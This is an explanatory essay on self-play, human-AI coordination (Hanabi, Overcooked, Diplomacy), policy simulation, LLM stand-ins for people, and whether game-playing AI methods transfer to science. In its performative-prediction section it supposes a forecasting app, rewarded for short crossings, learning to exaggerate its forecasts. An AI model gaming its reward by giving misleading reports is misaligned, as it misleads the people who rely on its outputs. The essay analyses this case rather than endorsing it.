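A program that has mastered a card game by self-play may do badly with a human partner. We can write down the rules of a card game exactly, which no chemist can do for a reacting molecule, so the program's simulator is right about the cards. But the rules don't determine how people will play their cards.

### The guarantee in two-player contests

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Two strategies for such a game are in equilibrium if neither player can do better on average by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose at random, with each option equally likely.

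In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its user a minimum average result against any opponent. If the strategy earns *v* on average against the matching equilibrium strategy, the opponent can't gain by switching to another one, so the user's average can't fall below *v*. In a balanced game, such as chess with the players alternating colours, *v* is zero, so the user doesn't lose on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trace this guarantee to John von Neumann in 1928 and add that sound self-play algorithms converge to such a strategy, given enough computation and memory.

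This helps explain how programs that had never played a person could beat champions. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a tiny game in which a program moves and a person replies. In the competitive version, the program picks the move that earns it 3 against the person's best reply, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the program picks the move that would earn both players 8 with a good reply, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

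The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average also holds in games with hidden information. According to Quanta Magazine, the poker program Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm created, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play in January 2017. But the guarantee doesn't cover a trained network, which only approximates an equilibrium strategy, so opponents could still beat the Go program KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones that they could capture. Even a true equilibrium strategy may not beat a weak opponent. For example, someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

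With three players the guarantee fails, even if the winnings add up to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them 1 each. If everyone chooses at random, nobody can do better by switching, and all three break even on average. But if two of them secretly follow the same list of coin tosses, the third differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average, whatever he does. Self-play has still produced strong programs for six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate.

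### Private conventions in Hanabi

Partners who share a score have no reason to trick each other, but they need conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is an example, since it works as well as driving on the right as long as everyone does it.

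*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows the difficulty of coordinating with a stranger through a game about levers. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. A separately trained agent will probably have settled on a different one, so the two average 0.11. They should both pull the lever that pays 0.9, because it's the only one they can single out without having met.

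Hanabi is a much richer game with the same problem. The players cooperate to lay down cards of five colours in order, for at most 25 points, but can see only each other's hands. They exchange information through a limited supply of hints about colour or number, so a hint often has to mean more than it literally states. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired agents that had never played together:

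| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had invented private codes. One used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play discourages such codes by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so that a code based on one particular colour stops working. The added task of predicting whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard encourages the agent to rely on what the hints literally reveal.

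Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a leading self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. The other-play agent did better with 15 of the 20 decks and worse with three. This is a clear difference for such a small trial, but the other-play agent's score was close to the 15 or so that an earlier program with hand-written rules had achieved with people. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting points, so its scores with similar agents were a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

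### Putting the partner in the simulator

Carroll and colleagues had found a similar gap a year earlier in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points, as many times as they can in the time allowed. In one kitchen, where the cooks have to circle a central counter, agents trained by self-play usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into anyone going the other way until that person gave in. In another kitchen, the agents waited by one pot for soup while their human partner filled the other.

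Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook with this network. For comparison, a second agent learned by self-play and a third learned in a small population of agents. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the imitation network scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

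The researchers had left out 41 games in which people, apparently to see what the agent would do, mostly watched it or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). People also learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitation couldn't do, so the gap was smaller with people than in simulation.

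Carroll and colleagues trained their agent by treating the actions of a model that imitated human players as part of the environment. The rules of *Overcooked* alone determine the best score two perfectly coordinated cooks could reach, but an agent that cooks with a person also needs a model of that person. Advising a tired player in tournament chess similarly requires a model of the player. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't need a model of its opponent.

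A search can also fail when its model of the partner is wrong. In one test, a planning program in a cooking game looked ahead using one imitation of a human player, but its partner was a second imitation trained on different games. The program often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing, although it did well when it planned with the model that controlled its partner.

The score may not match what a partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game that also has tomatoes. Tomato soup takes more moves, so agents trained for the highest score make only onion soup. When they are paired with a partner who dislikes onions and is trying to cook tomatoes, they disrupt the partner's plan.

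### Diplomacy with and without human games

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and each depends on support from others who may betray them. In the version researchers use most, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play with no human games. It became superhuman at a two-player variant of Diplomacy with the same map and nearly all the same rules as the seven-player game. In the seven-player game, an agent trained on human games did extremely badly when it joined six copies of DORA, and a single DORA did worse than the six human-trained agents it joined. Each way of playing worked among players who shared it, just as driving on the left works where everyone does it. No humans played in these seven-player tests.

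The 2022 agents, called Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from the way people play. Suppose a player is choosing between moves, *h* is the probability that a person would choose a given move, and *u* is how much that move is worth. After enough search, the player chooses each move with a probability proportional to:

*h* · *e*^(*u*/*λ*)

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and B is worth 0.1 more. With *λ* = 1, the player chooses B 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With *λ* = 0.1 it chooses B 23% of the time, and with *λ* = 0.01 nearly always. Training modeled players as having a range of *λ* values, while Diplodocus itself used a low one. Diplodocus therefore learned to respond well to people without copying their mistakes.

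Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of their program in 200 games against 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and came first and third in a rating that adjusted for opponents' strength. The program still learned largely through self-play, but records of human games kept its play close to the conventions that people use.

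### Self-play in many kitchens

Later research makes the failures of 2019 and 2020 look less inevitable. Carroll and colleagues had guessed that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this with a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agent played only with itself, but it couldn't rely on a habit such as always going clockwise, because that doesn't help in a kitchen without a circular route.

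The new agent played with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than an agent that had practised in those kitchens with a varied population of partners, but lower than E3T, then the best method for a single kitchen, which had also practised there. People nevertheless rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often. In 100 other unfamiliar kitchens, the single-kitchen agents scored nothing.

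Agents trained in varied kitchens can still develop private conventions, however. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents on a simpler task in which both players must go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play in varied settings handled new goal positions well, but their scores dropped with new partners. They therefore trained several such agents separately, then trained a new agent with these agents and their earlier, less skilled versions as partners. In a trial of *Overcooked* with 73 people, the new agent scored higher than agents trained with five other methods, including the one from Jha and colleagues. The trial did not include E3T.

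These agents learned to work with people without training on any human games. Carroll and colleagues had warned against expecting this from self-play. But getting out of someone's way is useful in almost any kitchen, so an agent can learn to do it without playing with people. Many other human conventions are arbitrary. As Bakhtin and colleagues point out, agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. Language models can cooperate in English because they have learned from a huge record of its use.

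### When people react to the model

A government's tax rules may be as precise as the rules of Hanabi, but they don't determine how hard people will work, what they will hide or whom they will vote for. A social simulator has to model all of that, and people, unlike crystals, may change their behaviour when someone acts on its results.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past behaviour can't be trusted to predict the effects of a new policy. People behaved as they did partly because of the old policy, and they will adjust to the new one. Suppose unemployment in some country follows this rule, with everything in per cent:

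unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy where people have expected 2% inflation for decades, the data perfectly fit a formula that leaves out expectations: unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. According to this formula, 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 3%, and a program searching for the best policy would choose 12%, which appears to eliminate unemployment. But once people expect 12%, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation stays at 12%. Testing the formula against the old data would not have revealed the mistake, because expected inflation never changed in that data.

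Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what they can do, then work out how they would respond to each policy. This helps only if those parts of the model are right and stay the same when the policy changes.

A forecast can also change what it forecasts, even when no policy changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called this *Performative Prediction*. Suppose an app announces how long it will take to cross a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge if the announced time is long. If the app announces *f* minutes, the crossing takes 60 − *f*/2 minutes, so an announcement of 50 leads to a crossing of 35. If the app then announces each day's crossing time as the next day's forecast, the crossing takes 42.5 minutes, then 38.75, and eventually settles at 40, where the forecast is accurate because of how drivers respond to it.

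If drivers react more strongly, the same procedure can fail. With a crossing time of 100 − 1.5*f*, an announcement of 40 would still come true, but an app that starts by announcing 50 gets crossing times of 25, then 62.5, then 6.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data converges if people react weakly enough to its predictions and the way its errors are measured meets certain conditions.

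A forecast that comes true isn't necessarily the best one to make. In the first version of the example, announcing a 60-minute crossing would reduce the actual time to 30 minutes, so an app rewarded for short crossings would learn to exaggerate. Drivers would eventually notice and stop believing it, which would change the formula relating announcements to crossing times, as Lucas warned.

### Taxes learned in a simulated economy

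In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) followed part of Lucas's advice by simulating workers whose behaviour is not fixed in advance. The workers have different skills. They gather and trade wood and stone and build houses for money, which takes effort. A planner agent sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally. The workers learn to do well under the taxes while the planner learns which taxes produce the best combination of equality and total output. Some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

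The planner's taxes improved the combined measure of equality and output by 16% over the best standard alternative, a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner's schedule was unusual, with a higher top rate and larger net payments to the poor.

Zheng and colleagues then had people recruited online play a version of the game for money. In these games, a learned tax did about as well as Saez's formula on equality and output, and better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. It was encouraging that a policy designed entirely in simulation worked with real people, but the 16% advantage on the original measure did not carry over.

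The game also leaves out most of what makes taxation hard. Its workers can't emigrate, hire an accountant or vote the planner out. The programmers chose both the actions available to them and the reward they learn to pursue. A trial with people playing the same game can show whether they behave like the simulated workers, but not how they would respond to taxes on their own wages.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

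Trials with people are expensive, so researchers who build cooperative agents increasingly test them on imitations of human players, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* notes. Some social scientists also hope to test surveys, messages or policies on people simulated by language models before trying them on real people.

The best-known attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions from a long-running social survey as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

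The model matched a person's answers about 69% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so Park and colleagues report the model's accuracy as 85% of the rate at which people match themselves. The simulated people reproduced the results of four out of five published experiments, the same four that the real participants reproduced. The model was less accurate at predicting what individuals did in economic games with money at stake.

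Defenders can also point to *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones. The predictions were just as good for unpublished experiments, so the model couldn't simply have remembered the results. However, GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

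A program can match people's survey answers well without using any information about them as individuals. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a program that always answers yes is right 80% of the time. When Park and colleagues gave the model only a person's basic demographic details, its relative accuracy was still 71%, compared with 85% when it had the interviews, so the interviews added 14 points.

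*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) later focused on differences between individuals, comparing people with language-model versions of themselves in 19 new studies. The models used detailed information each person had already provided. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their simulated twins averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. The extra information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of the average answer. Simulated people may therefore help a company learn which of two messages is more persuasive, but they will probably be much less useful for predicting how a particular customer will respond.

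Simulating a society is harder still, because its members influence each other and small errors in their behaviour can build up. Researchers have simulated societies for decades by giving each simulated person simple rules, and critics have long complained that the rules were arbitrary and the results poorly tested. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) review simulations that use language models instead, and argue that the models may make these problems worse. The simulated people sound more realistic, but nobody can inspect the rules they follow, and many studies check mainly whether their behaviour looks believable.

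Larooij and Törnberg use the method themselves in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), which simulates a minimal social network whose users are language models. The network developed echo chambers, a few users got most of the attention, and several proposed remedies helped only modestly. The results suggest that these problems could arise even on a very simple platform, and researchers can then look for evidence of this on real platforms.

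Survey experiments also leave Lucas's question open. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people responded to past policies, and it may be able to predict how they would respond to a new one, which the formula for inflation could not do. Researchers could test this by publishing a simulation's predictions before a new tax takes effect and comparing them with what people then earn, spend and declare. Asking people in advance how they will react would be a weaker test, since they may not know.

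## The argument that the method carries over to science

Economists can compare a simulated tax with real behaviour only after the tax takes effect, and most sciences impose some delay of this kind. Many researchers still expect the method that mastered Go to make discoveries in them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Self-play and search found strategies in board games that no human expert knew.
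2. They succeeded because the games offered a vast number of options, a clear objective, and plenty of data or an accurate, efficient simulator.
3. Many scientific problems have these features, or researchers can supply them.
4. Similar discoveries should therefore follow in science.

The claim about board games is well supported. Players learned new ideas from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, even though KataGo's failure to recognize doomed rings of stones and the Nim experiments show that such programs have blind spots. The rest of the argument depends on whether the list of features is complete and how many sciences have those features.

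### Hassabis's three criteria

In the slides for his 2024 Nobel lecture, Demis Hassabis described a suitable problem for AI as one with a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function, and lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. In a combinatorial space, each further choice multiplies the possibilities. A protein chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds possible at each position, can have about 10¹³⁰ sequences. An objective function gives each candidate a number to maximise or minimise. For protein folding, Hassabis cites the biochemist Christian Anfinsen's hypothesis that a chain takes the shape with the least free energy.

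A program can learn from data or a simulator which regions of the space are promising, and the objective then guides its search within them. Near the end of the lecture, Hassabis went from "Finding the best Go move" to "Finding the best molecule in chemical space" on consecutive slides, and claimed that many problems fit the approach.

Hassabis and Manyika discussed a looser version in 2026. In this version, a problem doesn't have to start out combinatorial if researchers can convert it, and the simulator can be one that a program learns. Much of the argument depends on the simulator being accurate. Hassabis didn't repeat the word "accurate", but he was speaking in an interview, so this may mean nothing.

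### What else the games had

Go had other advantages that aren't on the list. Its simulator could not be wrong, a failed trial used almost no resources, and every game ended with a result that nobody could dispute. AlphaZero lost 140 million games of Go in training, because it played both sides, and those losses did no harm.

Board games can't show which of these advantages were essential, because they had all of them. Cases that lack one or more are better evidence:

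| Case | Simulator | Trials on the target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero at Go | Exact | Unlimited and almost free | Superhuman play |
| MuZero at Go | Learned, approximate | Unlimited and almost free | Superhuman play |
| Robot hand with a Rubik's Cube | Approximate | Slow but harmless | Solved real cubes, with caveats |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | Approximate, based on detailed records | Few, but easy to measure | Saved 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
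| GNoME's crystals | Approximate | Slow and expensive | 736 independent matches and many doubtful predictions |

Timothy B. Lee, otherwise a sceptic, concedes in Understanding AI that training in simulation worked for OpenAI's robot hand. After OpenAI trained the software in simulation, it could solve a physical cube. During training, OpenAI randomly varied the friction, the size of the cube and other properties so that the real hand would seem like one more variation. Lee says such a simulation only has to be good enough for the skill to transfer.

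An approximate simulator can therefore be enough. But MuZero could correct its model against the real game, and engineers could easily test whether the robot hand and the scheduling rule worked. Only the crystal work resembles an open scientific problem, and its result is the most disputed. Five cases can't establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that Hassabis's three features are sufficient.

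David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton describe a similar limit in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They list many successes of reinforcement learning in simulators, most of them in games, but write that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from simulation, where problems are closed and have one precisely defined reward, to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards seem ill-defined. Two items on their list, the Rubik's Cube and the cooling of data centres, involve physical equipment, but both are engineering tasks with easily measured results.

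### Building a simulator without the answer

Researchers can often turn a scientific question into a search, but giving the search a good objective is harder. For example, people want a drug that relieves a disease without harming the patient, but no formula can score a molecule for that. Chemists may instead score how tightly the molecule binds to one protein, but a molecule that binds tightly can still be poisonous.

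Lee's main objection is that the hardest failures to prevent are the ones nobody has thought of, and a programmer is likely to leave those out of the simulator. Suppose an AI designs rockets by launching them in a simulated world. Real rockets can fail because someone orders a part that can't withstand the heat, or leaves a step off the pre-launch checklist. A programmer who understands such a mistake can build it into the simulator, but could just as well warn the engineers.

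This makes the plan circular, because building the simulator requires the knowledge it was meant to supply. Lee concludes that AI systems would have to collect data in the same slow ways as people, by driving real cars and launching real rockets.

The objection is too strong. Ken Thompson programmed only the rules of chess, yet he learned something about two bishops that nobody had put into the program. A simulator has to contain the causes of a failure, but the programmer doesn't have to foresee the failure. For example, fuel can slosh in its tank and push a rocket off course. If the simulator treats the fuel as a liquid in a moving container, the fuel will slosh even if the programmer has never heard of the problem. But if the programmer saves computing time by treating the fuel as a fixed weight, the simulated rocket will stay on course.

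This reply works where scientists know the relevant theory and a computer can compute its consequences. It doesn't help with the forgotten checklist step, because no theory predicts what a tired technician will forget. It doesn't help with a living cell either, because biologists have no complete set of equations for one. Even where the reply works, scientists can use the simulator only to find consequences of the theory, not errors in it.

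Another reply is that a program can learn a simulator from data, so nobody has to understand the system first. Hassabis points to video models such as Google's Veo 3, which learned from a few billion videos to imitate flowing liquids, reflections and shadows. A learned model can also produce more than its training data contained. AlphaFold, for example, predicted more than 1,300 protein structures for each measured one it was trained on.

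Even if this reply is correct, part of Lee's argument still holds, because someone has to collect the data. Waymo could improve its simulator with records of tens of millions of miles on real roads, but China can't carry out practice invasions of Taiwan to collect similar data. A learned simulator is also most reliable for cases like those in its data, and a search for something new moves away from them. AlphaFold reduces this danger by giving a confidence score for each part of a prediction, which Google DeepMind cites as one reason researchers prize it. A search could use such scores to discard doubtful candidates, but it would also discard many of the most novel ones.

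Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author and a founder of reinforcement learning, is more pessimistic about simulators than Lee. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’* quotes him as saying that the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is "microscopic". He also thinks nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds. His view rests on what he calls the big world hypothesis, that reality is always larger than an agent's model of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* studies a version in which the agent is constrained, whatever its capacity, because it is part of its environment.

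The hypothesis rules out a simulator of everything, but most scientific questions don't need one. An eclipse table leaves out nearly everything in the universe and is still accurate to within seconds. Sutton's point is stronger when researchers can't tell in advance which omissions matter, as with Lee's rocket.

### From a ranked list to a discovery

When a problem has every feature on the list, a search in the simulator returns a ranked list of candidates. In Go, the top candidate is already a move in the real game, but in chemistry it is only a suggested molecule. Google DeepMind describes its AlphaEvolve program's top-scoring candidates in fields such as materials as leads, because someone still has to make and measure a promising catalyst.

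Good leads can greatly speed up discovery. Suppose one compound in 1,000 works, and a laboratory can test 100 a year. If it picks them at random, it can expect one success every ten years. If a search raises the success rate of the compounds it tests to 5%, the laboratory can expect five a year.

But this kind of improvement has a limit. Even a perfect list would give only 100 successes a year, 20 times as many as before. To get more, the laboratory would have to test faster, though a better search could still find compounds that work better. The time saved is also limited. If a project takes three months to find a hypothesis and nine to test it, an AI that produces the hypothesis instantly shortens the project by only a quarter.

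Google DeepMind calls this the validation bottleneck. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by conjecture and refutation. AI has made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting them remains slow and expensive. Mathematics is partly an exception because a computer can check a formal proof. Even there, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them.

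The argument that the method will produce similar discoveries because the problems are suitable therefore leaves out most of the work in an experimental science. A well-designed search should suggest better experiments, but the number of discoveries that follow depends on how quickly people can run those experiments.

### Learning from the world itself

Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from the world instead of a simulator. Their April 2025 paper (dated in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*) contrasts the "era of human data", in which language models learn from what people have written, with a coming "era of experience". Agents would then pursue goals over months or years and learn from the results of their own actions. A scientific agent might monitor sensors, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

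Their reward would also come from a different source. Developers often train language models on human ratings, and an expert who rates an experiment before anyone runs it will tend to favour ideas that already look sensible. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of Move 37, which commentators thought was a mistake and human raters might have given a thumbs-down. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action brings about. People can still provide these, for example by reporting whether a cake they ate was tasty rather than guessing from the recipe.

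Silver and Sutton also argue from history. An agent trained on the human thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments. Silver and Sutton conclude that without contact with the world, even a sophisticated agent will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

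This argument counts against simulators as much as against books. Astronomers in 1850 would have built a simulator of the solar system from Newton's laws, and an agent could have practised in it forever without encountering the irregularity in Mercury's orbit that later supported general relativity.

Silver and Sutton don't always distinguish the two kinds of experience. For an agent that looks for stronger materials, they suggest a reward based on measurements from a materials simulator. That reward would depend on the programmers' theory of materials, which is itself human knowledge. Their proposal for planning is more consistent. Like MuZero, the agent would build its own model, use it to look ahead, and correct it whenever a prediction failed.

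Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on these ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that the London-based company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It was Europe's largest ever seed investment. In Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company says it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs.

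What agents can discover depends largely on where that experience comes from. Several of the people Silver has hired did their best-known work in simulated worlds. Three worked on AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and one of the three, Wojciech Czarnecki, also trained teams of agents to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game. Agents might well learn motor skills and planning in such worlds, and could work out unknown consequences of known physics. But if the company wants them to discover physics that nobody knows, they will need experience from outside the programs people write.

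Sutton has taken a harder line than in the joint paper. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab together, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that agents have to keep updating their approximations of the world because it is so much more complex than any simulator.

### What real trials cost

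Particle physicists raised practical objections when Silver spoke at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports an example from Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a person adjusts the magnets that keep the protons on course. An agent could in principle learn the job by trial and error, but one error would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe.

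Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are quick and nearly free. Experiments on a physical system take time and money. He also thought particle physics was a poor place to look for a new theory, since existing theories already predict some quantities to several decimal places. He preferred problems such as the flow of the atmosphere, where large-scale behaviour is hard to derive from first principles.

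Silver agreed that reinforcement learning isn't always the right tool. He recommended it for areas where mistakes are small and an agent can learn from them how to avoid big ones. This works if small mistakes resemble big ones, as when a driver who brakes slightly late learns something about braking much too late. But a drug that does no harm in a week may damage the liver after a year, which a short trial would not detect.

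The number of trials is a problem even when every mistake is harmless. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. A laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need about 120 years to run as many. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs from people and then generated a hundred million. Running a hundred million experiments at the same rate would take about 274 years.

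Most laboratories are far slower. The A-Lab, where robots tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days, would have run about 20 experiments a day if it had averaged six attempts per compound. At that rate, 44 million experiments would take about 6,000 years.

Some goals allow hardly any trials. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working to reduce global warming could take its reward from measured levels of carbon dioxide. But there is only one atmosphere, and billions of people affect it. The agent might wait years for the reward to change and still not know whether its advice had caused the change.

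Silver and Sutton accept that physical trials, such as those for a new drug, will still take time. They count this as a possible safety benefit because it may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. It would also slow the scientific discoveries that they expect at "an unprecedented pace".

### How prior knowledge saves trials

The figure of 120 years assumes that an agent in a laboratory would learn as AlphaZero did, starting from random moves. Starting that way was practical for AlphaZero because it could play games so quickly. Even someone who plays chess every day for a lifetime plays only about one game for every 200 in AlphaZero's training, yet people can become very good with the help of books and teachers. Prior knowledge would have to reduce the number of experiments by a factor of 120 for the laboratory to finish in a single year.

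Savings on that scale are possible in principle. Suppose exactly one of a million compounds has some property. Testing them one at a time would take half a million tests on average. A chemist who knew enough to rule out half of the remaining compounds with each test would need only about 20, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Few real experiments divide the possibilities so evenly, but chemists consult the periodic table for the same reason, to narrow the possibilities before they start testing.

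According to Kahn, reinforcement learning purists such as Silver argue that an AI will have to discard human knowledge and learn from first principles to reach superintelligence. If an agent in a laboratory discarded the periodic table, the laboratory would have to pay for the experiments to rediscover it. AlphaProof began with human code, mathematics and proofs rather than from first principles.

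An agent that keeps human knowledge can also keep the mistakes in it, as in Silver and Sutton's historical example. One solution is to treat that knowledge as a first guess that results can overturn. AlphaZero's search used its network's suggestions this way, so it could still choose a move that the network had rated poorly.

This is harder with few trials. Suppose the odds against an idea are 1,000 to 1, and each experiment gives a result that is twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Ten such results in a row would bring the odds to about even, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. AlphaZero could run ten simulations in a few thousandths of a second. A biologist whose experiments take a week each would need ten weeks, and would probably never start on an idea that seemed so unlikely.

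Prior knowledge therefore makes real experiments practical partly by steering agents away from the surprises that Silver hopes for. Google DeepMind describes a similar tension in language models that propose hypotheses. Models tuned for caution tend to propose what is already known, while those tuned for originality are more likely to be wrong. Language models also lack knowledge that scientists rarely write down, such as how to get a particular cell line to grow.

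### Evidence from laboratories

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist shows how few experiments an AI may need when it starts with a lot of human knowledge. It is a system of language-model agents that read the literature and propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz at Stanford University used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring process that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz picked two drugs from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also encouraged the cells to regenerate.

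The comparison is too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five drugs work and chance decided who picked which, Co-Scientist would have both 30% of the time. The experiment still tested its suggestions, because the drugs could have failed in the cells. But laboratory cells are also a stand-in for a patient, and many drugs that work on cells fail in people.

In another case, the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist about a problem that his team had taken most of a decade to solve. The team had not published its solution. Within two days, the system returned five ranked explanations. The first matched the team's finding that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Google DeepMind says this insight would have saved the team years. It might have, but Penadés could recognise the right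 answer immediately because his laboratory had already done the experiments, and a team without those results would have had five plausible explanations to test.

Both accounts come from Co-Scientist's developer, which had an incentive to choose successes, and they don't show how often the system's suggestions fail. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the project, warns that one invented claim deep in a long output can make all of it worthless, and finding that claim may take an expert.

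These cases also give little support to the argument from Go. Co-Scientist found its candidates by drawing on what people had written, without millions of trials in a simulator of the liver or bacteria. Its success is better evidence for combining human knowledge with a few well-chosen experiments than for AlphaZero's method.

Automated laboratories could make more experiments affordable. At the A-Lab, where language models proposed the first recipes, the corrected success rate was 63%. Better recipes for similar targets could therefore raise the laboratory's output by about 60% at most. To increase output further, the laboratory would need faster robots or more furnaces.

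Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that these laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. The company has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it pays independent scientists to test hypotheses they develop with Co-Scientist. If those scientists publish every hypothesis they test, including the ones that fail, outsiders could calculate a success rate and compare it with that of experts working without the system.

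## The argument that reasoning skill carries over to science

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist suggested drugs for liver fibrosis without searching a simulator, so any practice that makes such a system reason better might improve its suggestions, even if the practice has nothing to do with medicine. This is the other way success at Go could matter to science. AlphaZero's discoveries are about board games, so chemists can't use them. But a language model that practises for long enough on games, proofs or programs might learn to go through every case or notice its own mistakes, and it could then do the same with a question about molecules.

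Errors in a simulator matter less for this argument. Suppose a physics simulator uses half the true strength of gravity. The gentlest throw that reaches a basket in the simulator will fall short in the real world. A language model that practises on problems from the same simulator can still learn to treat horizontal and vertical motion separately, and it will get the right answers once someone gives it the true value for gravity. But a model can also learn bad habits from a simulator. If the simulator has no friction, the model may learn to leave friction out of its reasoning.

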